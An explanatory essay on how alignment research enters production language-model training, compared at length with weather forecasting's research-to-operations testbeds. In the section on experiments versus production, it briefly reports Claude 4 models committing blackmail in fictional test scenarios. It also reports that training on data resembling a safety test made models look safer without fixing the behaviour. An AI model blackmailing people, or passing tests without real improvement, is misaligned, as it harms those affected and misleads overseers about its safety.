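# How alignment research reaches production AI training, and what weather forecasting can teach about it

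## What does it mean for an alignment method to enter production training?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Much of it produces alignment methods, which are techniques applied mainly during training for purposes such as making a model honest or keeping it from sabotaging the work people give it. Researchers publish many of these methods, but a method reaches the public only when a developer builds it into a production training pipeline, the full sequence of training stages and checks that results in a released model. Outsiders know of few methods that have reached production.

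### The stages of training

A language model begins as a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which can continue a text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use. In midtraining, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen documents, often with a large share of mathematics, code and, lately, records of AI agents at work.

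Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Commercial developers seldom publish the quantities involved, so the best worked example is an open model. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model family, and the accompanying paper, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), reports how long each stage took for the 32-billion-parameter version.

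| Stage | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | What an alignment method can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 45 days | Which documents the model reads |
| Midtraining | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, about 1.5 days | The same, with a smaller and more deliberate selection |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, about 1 day | The same, for long documents |
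| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2 days, including tests | The example answers |
| Preference tuning | 18 hours for a set of trial runs, but several days in practice | Which answer counts as better |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days, then 21 more for an improved version | The tasks and the scoring |

The first version took 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That estimate excludes most of the research, because the team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The order of stages has become fairly standard. Instella-MoE, an open model from the chip maker AMD, was trained in the same order in 2026, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of midtraining.

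The stages also affect one another, and anything a developer adds early has to go through all the later ones. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens did part of the work of the separate stage that teaches a model to handle long documents, and the benefit carried over to the final model.

Developers evaluate models during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes testing snapshots of the model throughout training, then judging its risks from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Tests do not change a model, but after a bad result the developer may return to an earlier stage, or at least change the plan for the next model.

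Developers also make choices when they release a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to organisations that apply for access. These safeguards operate outside the model, whereas an alignment method changes the model itself. Anthropic released version 5.2 about ten weeks after 5.1, and each update is another opportunity to add or drop a method.

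### Who decides, and where a method can enter

An alignment method can enter at any training stage, and the developer decides whether it does. An outside researcher can publish a dataset, but someone inside the company has to add it to the training mix. At the Allen Institute, Ettinger and colleagues tested individual midtraining data sources in small, separate experiments, then ran central integration tests on whole candidate mixes. In a process like this, documents about good AI behaviour compete with mathematics and code for space in the mix.

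*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the routine at Anthropic. Staff form a hypothesis about what causes a bad behaviour and test it. They refine possible fixes against a held-out evaluation, a test kept apart from anything used to train or tune the method. Then they apply the fix in a large-scale run and watch for the expected improvement and any unexpected side effects. The paper does not cover who approves that last step.

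The stage at which a method enters training affects the decision to adopt it, because it determines how much time a mistake wastes. On the Olmo timings, a developer loses about 45 days if it has to undo a change to pretraining, but only a day or two, plus any post-training it has to repeat, if the change was to midtraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found that documents about well-behaved AI systems had most of their effect even when the model saw them only in midtraining, so a team could add them to a base model it already had. OpenAI researchers also chose midtraining when they tested the idea, explaining in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that changes there are easier to derisk than changes to pretraining and "therefore more likely to be adopted".

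### A scale of adoption

Adoption means regularly using a method to train released models. Much of what people call adoption falls short of that, so it helps to separate five steps.

1. A published result. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. The share of test questions on which the base model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%.
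2. Replication on a small open model. Delta learning, a recent approach to building the answer pairs for preference tuning, comes from general post-training research, but it shows the pattern. The Olmo 3 team used it, and Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, then used it in a model that activates only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Reuse of this sort is weaker evidence than a deliberate replication, which would repeat the original comparison.
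3. A trial in a copy of a production pipeline. OpenAI took a model the size of its o4-mini, trained it on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released, and put it through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in imitation of its own process. It left out safety training so as to isolate the effect.
4. Use in one released model, or one generation. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas that closely resembled one of its own safety tests. Kutasov and colleagues state that it trained no other production model on them.
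5. Standard use across releases. Anthropic applied another group of techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. One of them is training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values and character it wants the model to have.

Methods do not always move up this scale in order. Anthropic developed its techniques in-house, used them in products and then published them, so publication, the first step on the scale, came last. A method can also move back down, so being in use does not prove its merit. This happened with the synthetic dilemmas: Kutasov and colleagues judged that training on data so similar to the test was likely to fix the symptom but not the underlying problem.

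The widest gap is between the second and third steps. A university group with enough computing power can reach the second on its own, but not the third, because that requires copying the pipeline, which only the developer has.

### What outsiders can see

For a fully open model, anyone can read the training data and check whether a method is there. Liu and colleagues point out that such models are rare. The leading proprietary models come with too little detail about their training data and methods for others to reproduce them, and most "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, come with only part of their training recipe or none of it.

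The main public document about a commercial model is its system card, a report of test results that the developer issues at release. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, but less than one page describes the training data and process. On that page, Anthropic lists broad kinds of data (public web text, public and private datasets, text generated by other models) and says that post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution, but it does not name a particular alignment method. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these cards as they appear, found no meaningful difference between the newest training summary and earlier ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

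Papers from AI laboratories fill part of the gap, but each company decides what to publish. Both Anthropic examples on the scale above come from a single post. Commercial secrecy limits disclosure even when a company wants to be open. When Anthropic asked one of its models to check a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section against internal discussions, the instructions listed "competitively sensitive information" among the things Anthropic did not want to disclose.

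A method that no company mentions may have failed an internal trial, or it may be in daily use, so any count of known adoptions is a minimum.

### The safety tax

A developer weighs what a safety method achieves against what researchers call its safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the capability the model loses and the computing, time and engineering effort the method requires. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided this tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much less capable a model is with the method than without it. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release.

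Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment pipeline took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because the team could reuse data and code, so part of the alignment tax falls mainly on whoever goes first.

Leike also suggested measuring lost ability by how much extra computing a model needs in use to match its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

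Many papers use "alignment tax" to mean only the loss in performance. If a model's reasoning score is J₀ before safety training and J after it, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as J₀ − J when the score falls and zero otherwise. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the data or computing needed to bring a model to a stated safety target from the capability lost in reaching it, and measures the loss at that target. Fixing the target matters because a method that leaves the model unchanged also has zero tax, even though it makes the model no safer.

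Tice and colleagues call their method's alignment tax minimal because models trained on the alignment documents scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks. But the model that was given those documents throughout training dropped from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Some of that drop may be chance, because the team lacked the resources to repeat its runs with different random starting points. They also count complexity of implementation as part of the tax, and their method does better there because it adds documents to an existing training mix and needs no new algorithm.

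### How an experiment differs from a production run

Model size is the most obvious difference. Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in production, with benchmark scores often close to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The models were too small to use tools or work through long tasks, so the researchers had to measure alignment with two-option questions about imagined situations. A model's answers to such questions show little about how it would act.

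The data mix also differs between experiments and production. In its experiment, OpenAI midtrained only on the alignment documents, about 340 million tokens. In a midtraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, the same documents would make up about a third of one percent, alongside code, mathematics and general knowledge. A good experiment changes one thing, but in production other teams would be changing the rest of the mix at the same time.

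The experiment and production training also differ in what follows the base model. Tice and colleagues followed their base models with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, but no reinforcement learning. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed summaries of roughly 1.5 million reinforcement learning episodes from the final phase alone, drawn from thousands of training environments. A small experiment without reinforcement learning cannot show whether an early change in a model's character survives that much further training.

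A production run also serves many goals at once, and the balance among them shifts. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its data for teaching helpful and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat. That kind of data had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it was not enough once models used tools and acted on their own. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail that Claude 4 models committed in fictional test scenarios.

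Finally, failure has much worse consequences in production. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, or about $40,000 at the price the Olmo team used, and a negative result would still have been worth publishing. A developer that finds a fault late in a production run has to repeat work and delay a release. If it misses the fault, the faulty model reaches users. Some failures are also hard to notice. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to a safety test lowered the rate of bad behaviour on that test but not on held-out measures. A developer that relied on that test would have a model that looked safer, and could no longer use the test to check whether it was.

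Weather forecasting has faced a similar problem for much longer. A national weather service issues forecasts every day, so researchers have to improve its models while keeping them running, and the staff who run them answer for any upgrade that makes the forecasts worse. Meteorologists call the process of bringing research results into routine forecasting "research to operations". Over several decades, they have documented its failures and the remedies they tried. These remedies include testbeds, which the United States began setting up around 2000, where researchers and forecasters try new methods together under near-operational conditions. The comparison is limited because forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, while no observation shows so quickly whether an AI model is aligned.

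## Why did promising weather research fail to reach forecasters?

In the late 1990s, the United States spent about $500 million a year on weather forecasting research and development, most of it federal money. Internal reviewers had begun to question whether the national forecasting centres could use the results, while centres in other countries seemed to be improving. The agencies responsible asked a board of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to investigate. The board held a summer study in 1999 and published its findings as *From Research to Operations in Weather Satellites and Numerical Weather Prediction* (2000). The subtitle, *Crossing the Valley of Death*, borrowed an industry term for the gap between developing a technology and putting it to use.

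The board judged American atmospheric research to be strong. It found the weak point at the Environmental Modeling Center (EMC), the part of the National Weather Service that develops and runs the computer models behind almost all US forecasts.

### How a forecast is made

A numerical forecast begins with observations from instruments on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In a step called data assimilation, a computer combines these observations with a weather model's previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The model then uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. EMC's models do this for up to about 15 days ahead. The results go to 120 local forecast offices, as well as to other agencies and private companies, where forecasters use them to prepare forecasts and warnings.

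Research can improve any of these steps, but the steps depend on one another. A new instrument adds nothing to the model's forecast until someone writes software to assimilate its data, and a more accurate model is no use if it finishes after the forecast is due. The service also runs around the clock, so staff cannot shut it down to test a change. They need a parallel run, in which the new version processes the same incoming observations as the current one while the public still gets the current version's forecasts. The National Research Council board called this step essential because staff use it to make sure that a change does not make the forecasts worse.

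EMC could not take that step because it had no computer for parallel runs. It had just acquired a new IBM system but had no plan to get another computer for this purpose. It sometimes had to introduce a new model version without running it beside the old one. When a problem appeared, staff went back to the old version to keep the service going. Such a rollback shows little about the underlying research, because the fault might be a programming error that a few weeks of parallel running would have exposed.

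EMC had also given up routine verification, the comparison of its forecasts with the weather that followed. Although forecasts can soon be checked against the weather, the checking takes staff and resources, and the director of EMC's parent organisation told the board that it lacked them.

### Technical obstacles

Some of the delay had good technical reasons. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) and the Weather Service are both part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). GFDL developed an advanced hurricane model that needed more computing power than EMC had, so the Weather Service agreed to adopt it after the next supercomputer upgrade. The transfer took three years. Tests on the wide range of cases in daily forecasting revealed weaknesses in the model, but once in use it brought the largest reduction in hurricane track errors in many years.

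Waiting for a faster computer and testing the model on harder cases were sensible precautions. But in 2000, GFDL's researchers were still doing some of the maintenance and converting the code for EMC's new computer, because EMC had too few programmers to take over the work. The model was a vital part of the service and forecasters used it every hurricane season, but its upkeep still depended on a research laboratory. The National Research Council board therefore described the transition as far from complete.

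The new computer was part of the problem. A Commerce Department ruling kept EMC from buying the most advanced foreign machines of the type it was used to, so it switched to a machine that divides each job among many processors. It did so before it had the software and programming expertise to use the new machine efficiently.

The national weather radar network shows how a technical problem can last for years because nobody has time to work on it. The government had spent almost $1 billion on the network, and forecasters successfully used its data for short-term storm warnings. But nine years after the first radars appeared, EMC's models still did not use the detailed measurements. A radar detects echoes from rain and hail, and someone has to work out how to convert those into the winds, temperatures and moisture that a model needs. EMC had no new money to develop the conversion software,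 and its staff had more urgent work. Without that software, researchers could not find out how much the radar data would improve the forecasts.

The Weather Service also took more than a decade after the launch of the first weather satellite to start using satellite data routinely, and it took another five years for the data to reach the numerical models. During the first two decades of weather satellites, NASA ran a programme that developed new sensors, proved that they worked and handed them to NOAA. The board thought the programme was very effective, but it ended in 1982. At the summer study, agency managers suggested setting aside 10% of the cost of any new sensor for research and for getting its data into forecasts. For the radar network, that would have been nearly $100 million.

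### Money

EMC's regular budget covered 47% of its staff funding. The other 53% was "soft money", temporary funds that often came from other agencies with their own aims. EMC's managers had to spend time raising this money, and they had limited control over what their staff worked on because the agencies could attach conditions. The board considered soft money acceptable for some research, but not for an organisation that has to deliver a service every day.

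A method can also stall after a successful trial because the trial's funding was temporary. In December 1992, EMC and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) became the first centres to make routine ensemble forecasts, in which a model runs many times from slightly different starting points. When the results differ widely, the forecast is uncertain. Researchers realised they could use this spread to decide where extra observations would help most, and send aircraft to collect them. Two field experiments, FASTEX and NORPEX, showed that the approach improved forecasts of severe storms at moderate cost. By 2000 it was still not in routine use because no agency had funded the flights, which a forecasting service would have to pay for every year rather than only for the length of an experiment.

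The board wanted new money for EMC. If none was available, it recommended moving some funds from weather and climate research to EMC and to a programme that linked research with forecasting. Most of the board's members were researchers, so this advice went against their field's immediate interest, which makes their diagnosis more convincing.

### Organisation

The board wrote that the major challenges in moving a research result into operations are institutional, so more money would not have solved everything. It found that nobody at EMC or in NOAA's weather laboratories had the specific job of moving results into operations. Some people were responsible for research and others for operations, but the transfer between them depended on ad hoc arrangements. NOAA had at times used an informal group called the "troika", which was outside the normal lines of authority and budgeting. The Defense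 Department, by contrast, named a person responsible for transfer and required a transition plan as part of its budgeting.

For example, NOAA's Forecast Systems Laboratory spent years on a model that could produce a new short-range forecast for the continental United States every one to three hours, often enough to help with severe storms. The model worked, and EMC adopted it. But the adoption took about two years of joint development and testing, as well as a formal management agreement to ensure the two sides cooperated, even though both belonged to NOAA. Some of that time went to necessary tests, but the board blamed the slow pace on the difficulty of bringing anything into EMC that others had developed.

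Outside researchers also tended to work on a different model from the one forecasters used. The leading research model for regional weather was MM5, developed by Pennsylvania State University and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Its users included 44 US universities, 28 government agencies, 28 private companies and 60 foreign organisations. EMC instead ran its own model, Eta, which few outsiders used. Eta had some advantages, and the board did not claim that MM5 made better forecasts. The problem was that MM5's users were testing and improving a model that the Weather Service did not run. A researcher who found a better way to represent clouds in MM5 would have had to repeat much of the work in Eta to learn whether it helped there. Alignment researchers who test their methods on small open models are in much the same position.

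Researchers who wanted to study the operational model had trouble getting its output. EMC lacked the resources to make its data routinely available. It had no accessible archive of past forecasts and could not rerun a bad forecast to find out what had gone wrong. Its building had no room for visiting scientists, and the board also noted bullet holes in the windows and muggings in the car park.

The board considered smooth transfers unusual, and its one example avoided most of these obstacles. A joint programme of EMC's parent organisation and the National Science Foundation supported a doctoral student at the University of Oklahoma who developed a new method for predicting clouds in the Eta model. After finishing the degree, the student spent two more years at EMC as a visiting scientist, developing the method and testing it in many kinds of weather. EMC then adopted it, and its rainfall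 forecasts improved significantly. The student had worked on the right model from the start, and two organisations had paid for the long period of testing that a thesis does not normally include.

The two communities found it hard to end their separation even when everyone agreed that they should. When the board met, researchers and the Weather Service were already working on a single model, WRF, to replace both MM5 and Eta. Mass (2006), a University of Washington meteorologist, described the result as essentially two models under a single software "wrapper". NCAR and the Weather Service had each built their own core, the part of the program that calculates the motion of the air. The developers had hoped to move components such as cloud schemes freely between the cores, but this proved unworkable. Mass saw little objective evidence that keeping both cores was worth the effort.

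These cases support the view that money and organisation mattered more than weak science. The hurricane model, the rapid-update model, the cloud scheme and the targeted flights all worked, and nobody had been able to test the radar data properly. But the cases are not a representative sample. They were discussed at the summer study by EMC representatives, who had reason to emphasise a shortage of resources. The board also gave no count of methods that looked good in research but failed in realistic tests. There must have been some, and it was right not to adopt them.

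### How researchers and forecasters are judged

Researchers and forecasters also measured success differently. Ralph, Intrieri and colleagues (2013), many of whom ran programmes meant to bridge this gap, described it in *The Emergence of Weather-Related Test Beds Linking Research and Forecasting Operations*. Scientists get credit for publications, citations and patents, but tend not to get credit for the work that comes after publication, such as rewriting code for another organisation's computers or testing it through a whole winter.

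Forecasting services are judged on official scores. Under a US law on government performance, NOAA reports figures such as the average error in hurricane tracks and the warning time before tornadoes to the Commerce Department, the White House and congressional committees. If NOAA misses an ambitious target, the failure is public, so its managers have reason to promise only modest improvements, even when research suggests faster progress is possible. Modest targets give them less reason to adopt a new method, which costs money to install and may require staff to abandon tools they know.

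The official scores can also miss the improvements that matter most. NOAA measured its rainfall forecasts by a "threat score" for rain of at least one inch in 24 hours, forecast a day ahead. If *H* is the number of correct forecasts of such rain, *M* the number of times it fell without a forecast and *F* the number of false alarms, the score is

*H* / (*H* + *M* + *F*)

A perfect score is 1, and NOAA's was typically between 0.25 and 0.35, which means two or three misses or false alarms for every correct forecast. The most damaging storms, which can bring more than three to five inches in a day, are so rare that a method that greatly improved forecasts of them might hardly change the score.

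An official forecast usually combines many advances, so even when its score improves, nobody can easily trace the improvement back to one piece of research, as Ralph and colleagues noted. A laboratory that helps forecasters may therefore have little evidence that it did. This account of incentives is plausible, but it rests on experience, and Ralph and colleagues did not report how often a forecasting centre had turned down a good method to protect its scores.

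NASA and NOAA also differed in their attitudes to risk. The National Research Council's *Satellite Observations of the Earth's Environment* (2003) recounts that a head of NASA had encouraged the agency to accept a 30% failure rate in space missions for the sake of innovation. NOAA could not accept that rate for its weather satellites, because users needed uninterrupted data. Each attitude suits its agency's work, but the difference causes trouble when an instrument passes from one agency to the other.

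This second study also distinguished "pull", when forecasters ask for something and researchers develop it, from "push", when researchers develop something and then look for a use. Pull is simpler but rare. With push, the forecasting agency has to plan, pay for and carry out tests of whether the new method is useful, without knowing if the agency will gain anything. The study singled out ECMWF for doing this quickly and well.

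### The European centre

ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that produces global forecasts for its member states. By 2006, according to Mass, its global model was about a day ahead of the American one, so a six-day European forecast was roughly as good as a five-day American one. A few hours of that lead came from waiting longer for observations before starting the calculation. The British and Canadian models performed about as well as the American one, although the US had by far the largest meteorological community. The board had found in 2000 that foreign centres were often the first to use American research.

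ECMWF had many of the resources that EMC lacked. It had nearly twice the scientific staff and a narrower job, with no responsibility for detailed regional forecasts or real-time ocean forecasts. It also had more computing power and could run test versions beside the operational model. ECMWF allocates 25% of its computing time to operations, 50% to its own research and 25% to the member states (ECMWF, 2022), so testing and development do not have to rely on time left over from the daily forecast.

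Mass also thought that some much less expensive practices mattered. ECMWF held frequent workshops, ran an active visitor programme and had a clear strategy for developing its model, whereas the American centre had become intellectually isolated.

*The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the centre upgrades its forecasting system. Researchers first test each change alone. They then combine the accepted changes step by step, so that they can trace any problem to its source, and test the complete version. A working group from the research and forecast departments, with a chair from each, manages the last 8 to 12 months of the process. It decides which changes are ready and checks that the new version will not delay the forecasts.

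The research department then hands the new version to the forecast department, which runs it in parallel with the current one. A team independent of the developers evaluates the results, and member states receive the test data to try in their own systems. The working group advises the directors, who decide whether to switch. The parallel run continues for a final period of one or three months with the new version frozen (ECMWF, 2020).

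This process can delay an upgrade as well as speed one up. ECMWF planned to introduce one new version on 14 April 2017, but tests in December 2016 and January 2017 exposed problems that needed revisions. The version went into service on 11 July, about three months late, but ECMWF did not have to withdraw a faulty forecast. At EMC in the 1990s, users might have been the first to encounter such problems.

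The practice continues with machine-learning forecasting systems. ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026) announced that users had begun to receive test data from the next version of its physics-based model, starting with the run of 18 February. ECMWF also ran new versions of its AI forecasting models in parallel with the existing ones. The new physics-based and AI versions went into operation on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026).

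It is unclear from this comparison which of ECMWF's advantages mattered most, because the centre had more people, more computing power and fewer duties as well as better procedures, and no American centre had adopted its procedures without its resources. Buizza and colleagues were also describing the centre where they worked. But a joint working group costs little compared with a supercomputer, and the board listed clear responsibility for transfer among the changes EMC could make at little expense.

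Its first recommendation, which was more costly, was for NOAA to set up a facility at EMC with enough computers and staff to test promising research under nearly operational conditions. The staff would work with outside scientists on jobs that no single researcher could manage, including converting code and routinely verifying forecasts. In late 2000, the US Weather Research Program created a hurricane forecasting testbed to meet the same need, but placed it at the National Hurricane Center in Miami, where the forecasters worked.

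## How does a weather testbed take a project from proposal to routine use?

The Joint Hurricane Testbed started work at the National Hurricane Center in 2001. The leaders of the US Weather Research Program had hoped for about $100 million a year to connect research with forecasting. Ralph and colleagues report that NOAA instead received roughly $3 million a year for the programme, of which the hurricane testbed got between $1 million and $1.5 million. The testbed paid scientists to take methods that already worked in research, adapt them to the centre's needs and test them alongside forecasters.

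### Choosing the projects

Roughly every two years, the testbed invited proposals and published a ranked list of what forecasters needed. In *An Operational Assessment of the Joint Hurricane Testbed's First Decade*, Rappaport, Jiing and colleagues reproduce the list for the round that began in 2011. The hurricane centres in Miami and the central Pacific ranked 15 needs. The top need was guidance on when a storm would rapidly strengthen or weaken. The third was "guidance on guidance", or help in deciding how far to trust computer models that disagree, and the sixth was software that would save forecasters time. EMC added a list for its own models.

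The invitation also included the centre's computer configuration, its data formats and the criteria for final acceptance, so researchers knew before they applied what standards their method would have to meet.

Applicants sent a short letter, then a full proposal, which a seven-member steering committee scored. *U.S. Weather Research Program Joint Hurricane Test Bed* (Jiing, 2009) listed three members from NOAA, two from the Defense Department and two from universities. Members could not receive testbed money for projects while they served. *The Joint Hurricane Testbed* (Landsea and Murillo, 2014) described a scoring scheme that gave a proposal up to 50 points for technical merit, 30 for relevance to the programme's goals, 10 for the applicants' qualifications and 10 for cost.

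The committee also looked for evidence that a project's results were mature enough to improve forecasts under operational conditions, typically within one or two years. The *Joint NOAA, Navy, NASA Hurricane Test Bed Terms of Reference* (2002) required applicants to provide this evidence. The testbed's managers then funded proposals, starting with the highest-scoring, until the money ran out. In the second to fifth rounds, researchers sent 147 letters and 93 full proposals, and the testbed funded 52 projects.

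NOAA's own laboratories could compete for these grants, a policy that Rappaport and colleagues describe as one of the most contentious. NOAA's share of the money was 65% in 2002 and 49% in 2003.

### Testing on live data

Before a project began, the researcher and the testbed's director agreed on a timetable and a measure of success. The hurricane centre assigned points of contact, usually forecasters, who explained what the job required and later judged the results. The testbed employed a programmer, called the "facilitator", who helped convert the research code to run on the centre's type of computer with the centre's incoming data.

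The terms of reference provided for two tests. In the first, a functional test, testbed staff ran a prototype to see whether it worked with operational data and might improve forecasts. If the prototype met the agreed measure, the centre's director could approve the second, a small-scale parallel run in which the prototype produced results in real time and forecasters gave feedback. Testing usually covered one or two hurricane seasons.

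The tests ran on a separate computer system that closely matched the centre's own, because outsiders could not use the operational machines during the hurricane season. This copy let university researchers see how a method behaved in realistic conditions without putting any forecast at risk.

One weakness was that hurricane methods are best tested when forecasters are busiest. When a hurricane approached land, the centre's technical staff might have to postpone testbed work to support the forecasters or answer journalists.

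The steering committee reviewed two-year projects after their first year, and only three of the first 62 projects failed to win a second year of funding. Most of the selection therefore happened before the tests began or after they ended.

### The director's decision

At the end of a project, the researcher submitted a final report and the points of contact gave their views. The facilitator assessed how well the method fitted the centre's systems and what it would cost to install and support. Testbed staff combined all this into an evaluation for the director of the National Hurricane Center, who decided whether to accept the method. EMC made the decision for changes to the models it ran. According to Jiing, who directed the testbed, the hurricane centre's director considered four things:

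- Benefit: would the method make forecasts, or estimates of a storm's present state, more accurate?
- Efficiency: could forecasters use it easily in the time they had?
- Compatibility: would it work with the centre's hardware, software, data and communications?
- Sustainability: did the centre have the resources to run, upgrade and support it?

Only the first criterion concerns accuracy, and one of the most successful projects did little to improve accuracy but made a forecasting aid available more often. Forecasters had relied on GUNA, an average of the storm tracks from four computer models, which they couldn't get if any of the four was missing. GUNA was available for 72% of one-day forecasts in the test period and only 50% of five-day forecasts. A testbed project replaced it with CONU, which averaged whichever of five models were available, as long as there were at least two. CONU was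 about as accurate, but forecasters had it 91% of the time at one day and 85% at five days. They switched to it and later gave the project the second-highest rating in the testbed's first four rounds, tied with one other project.

The director could also defer a decision and ask for another season of tests. Once the director accepted a method, the forecasting centre became responsible for maintaining it.

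### Time and money

Landsea and Murillo give the timetable for the seventh round. The testbed invited proposals in August 2012, and researchers began work in September 2013. They were to test their methods in the 2014 and 2015 hurricane seasons and submit final reports in December 2015. Landsea and Murillo say the process takes four years from announcement to implementation.

Administration took up much of the first year. Rappaport and colleagues estimated that a funding cycle took about 15 months, partly because of legal reviews and partly because universities, companies and federal agencies had different procedures for receiving grants. If the money arrived late, a project could miss the hurricane season.

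The testbed received $13.46 million in its first ten years. A project got about $100,000 a year on average and never more than about $200,000, which was less than researchers could get from funders such as the National Science Foundation. Rappaport and colleagues thought the smaller grants might explain why the testbed never attracted more than about 40 letters in a round. Running costs were about $250,000 a year, half of which paid for the programmer.

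The testbed's director and two administrative assistants each spent a quarter of their time on it. The hurricane centre contributed the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff in total, spread across roughly 12 people, and covered most of this cost itself. This was a considerable commitment for an office of about 45 government employees, and some staff were sceptical at first.

By early 2012, forecasting centres had accepted about 40 projects. The testbed's ten-year budget works out to roughly $340,000 per accepted project. This figure excludes most of the centres' staff time and all the research that came before the testbed.

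### How wind speed probabilities reached the public

The testbed's highest-rated project began when marine forecasters at NOAA's Ocean Prediction Center asked the hurricane centre for more guidance on storms at sea. The first money came from the Insurance Friends of the National Hurricane Center, a consortium formed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 to speed up improvements in forecasting. John Knaff and Mark DeMaria then won a testbed grant for 2003 to 2005. DeMaria had been on the small team that helped establish the testbed.

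In this project, Knaff and DeMaria tried to improve a statistical model of storm intensity with new data and a neural network, but did not succeed in the time they had. They also tried to calculate the chance that strong winds would reach a particular place, and succeeded.

The calculation starts from the centre's official forecast of where a storm will go and how strong it will be. A program draws errors at random from those the centre made over the previous five years and applies them to the forecast, which produces 1,000 possible versions of the storm. A statistical model supplies the extent of the winds in each version. If *n* of the 1,000 versions bring winds above a given speed to a town, the town's probability is

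*n* / 1,000

On 1 September 2010, with Hurricane Earl off the US East Coast, the centre gave Nantucket a 74% chance of winds of at least 39 miles per hour in the next five days, and an 18% chance of hurricane-force winds, which are at least 74 miles per hour. A single forecast track cannot give an emergency manager that information. The method also suited the centre's work because it used official forecasts and error records that the centre already had.

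A second grant, for 2005 to 2007, covered work that helped people use the product. Knaff and DeMaria helped prepare training materials on how local forecasters could use the probabilities when deciding whether to issue hurricane watches and warnings. They also checked the probabilities against what happened. If the method is reliable, strong winds should reach about 20% of the places given a 20% chance.

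The hurricane centre adopted the probabilities as a routine product, in maps and text. When Rappaport and colleagues reviewed the testbed's first decade, the probabilities were the only new public products it had produced. Its other successes were internal tools for forecasters or changes to computer models. The testbed kept paying for improvements to the probabilities, including a project that began in 2013, ten years after the first grant.

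### Testbeds and proving grounds

Testbed work still includes developing the method. Once a method has passed that stage, a proving ground tests it in a full simulation of real-time operations. The test ends in a decision on whether to deploy it.

Ralph and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that a proving ground should produce. Staff measure a method's objective performance, such as its accuracy. They ask users whether the method helps and how it changes their workload. They also check that it is ready for production, with secure and reliable systems, backups, maintenance procedures and a way to archive and verify the results. A method could pass a testbed trial without all of this, because a researcher can restart a program that crashes, but forecasters need the method to work every day.

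The hurricane testbed could do both jobs for tools that the centre installed on its own systems. Elsewhere the National Weather Service separated the two jobs and created an Operations Proving Ground in Kansas City to test how new tools fit into the whole forecasting process.

Ralph and colleagues argue that the operational organisation should have the main responsibility for managing these final steps. They say that preparing a method for routine use takes so much effort that it could quickly use up the money a testbed has for developing and demonstrating new ideas. If the testbed had to pay for this work, each success would leave it with less money for new projects.

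This solution depends on the operational side having money for implementation. At the hurricane centre, implementation took about half a staff-year annually, and Jiing noted that operational centres received no funding for it. By late 2014, 43 of the 50 testbed projects that centres had accepted were in use, five were still waiting for full implementation, and two had turned out to be impossible to implement.

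### Demonstration measures

NOAA's public reporting encouraged modest targets, so Ralph and colleagues proposed that testbeds use separate "demonstration performance measures" that would stay inside the agency. Some would set harder targets for existing scores, such as reducing track errors faster. Others would cover important problems that the official scores missed, including extreme rainfall and rapid changes in a hurricane's strength.

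Researchers and forecasters would agree in advance on how to show that a method improved the chosen measure. They would then limit the trial to a small area, a short period or a few tools to keep the cost down. If the method worked in one region, they could test it more widely. The hurricane testbed already worked much like this, but Ralph and colleagues wanted explicit rules that other testbeds could follow.

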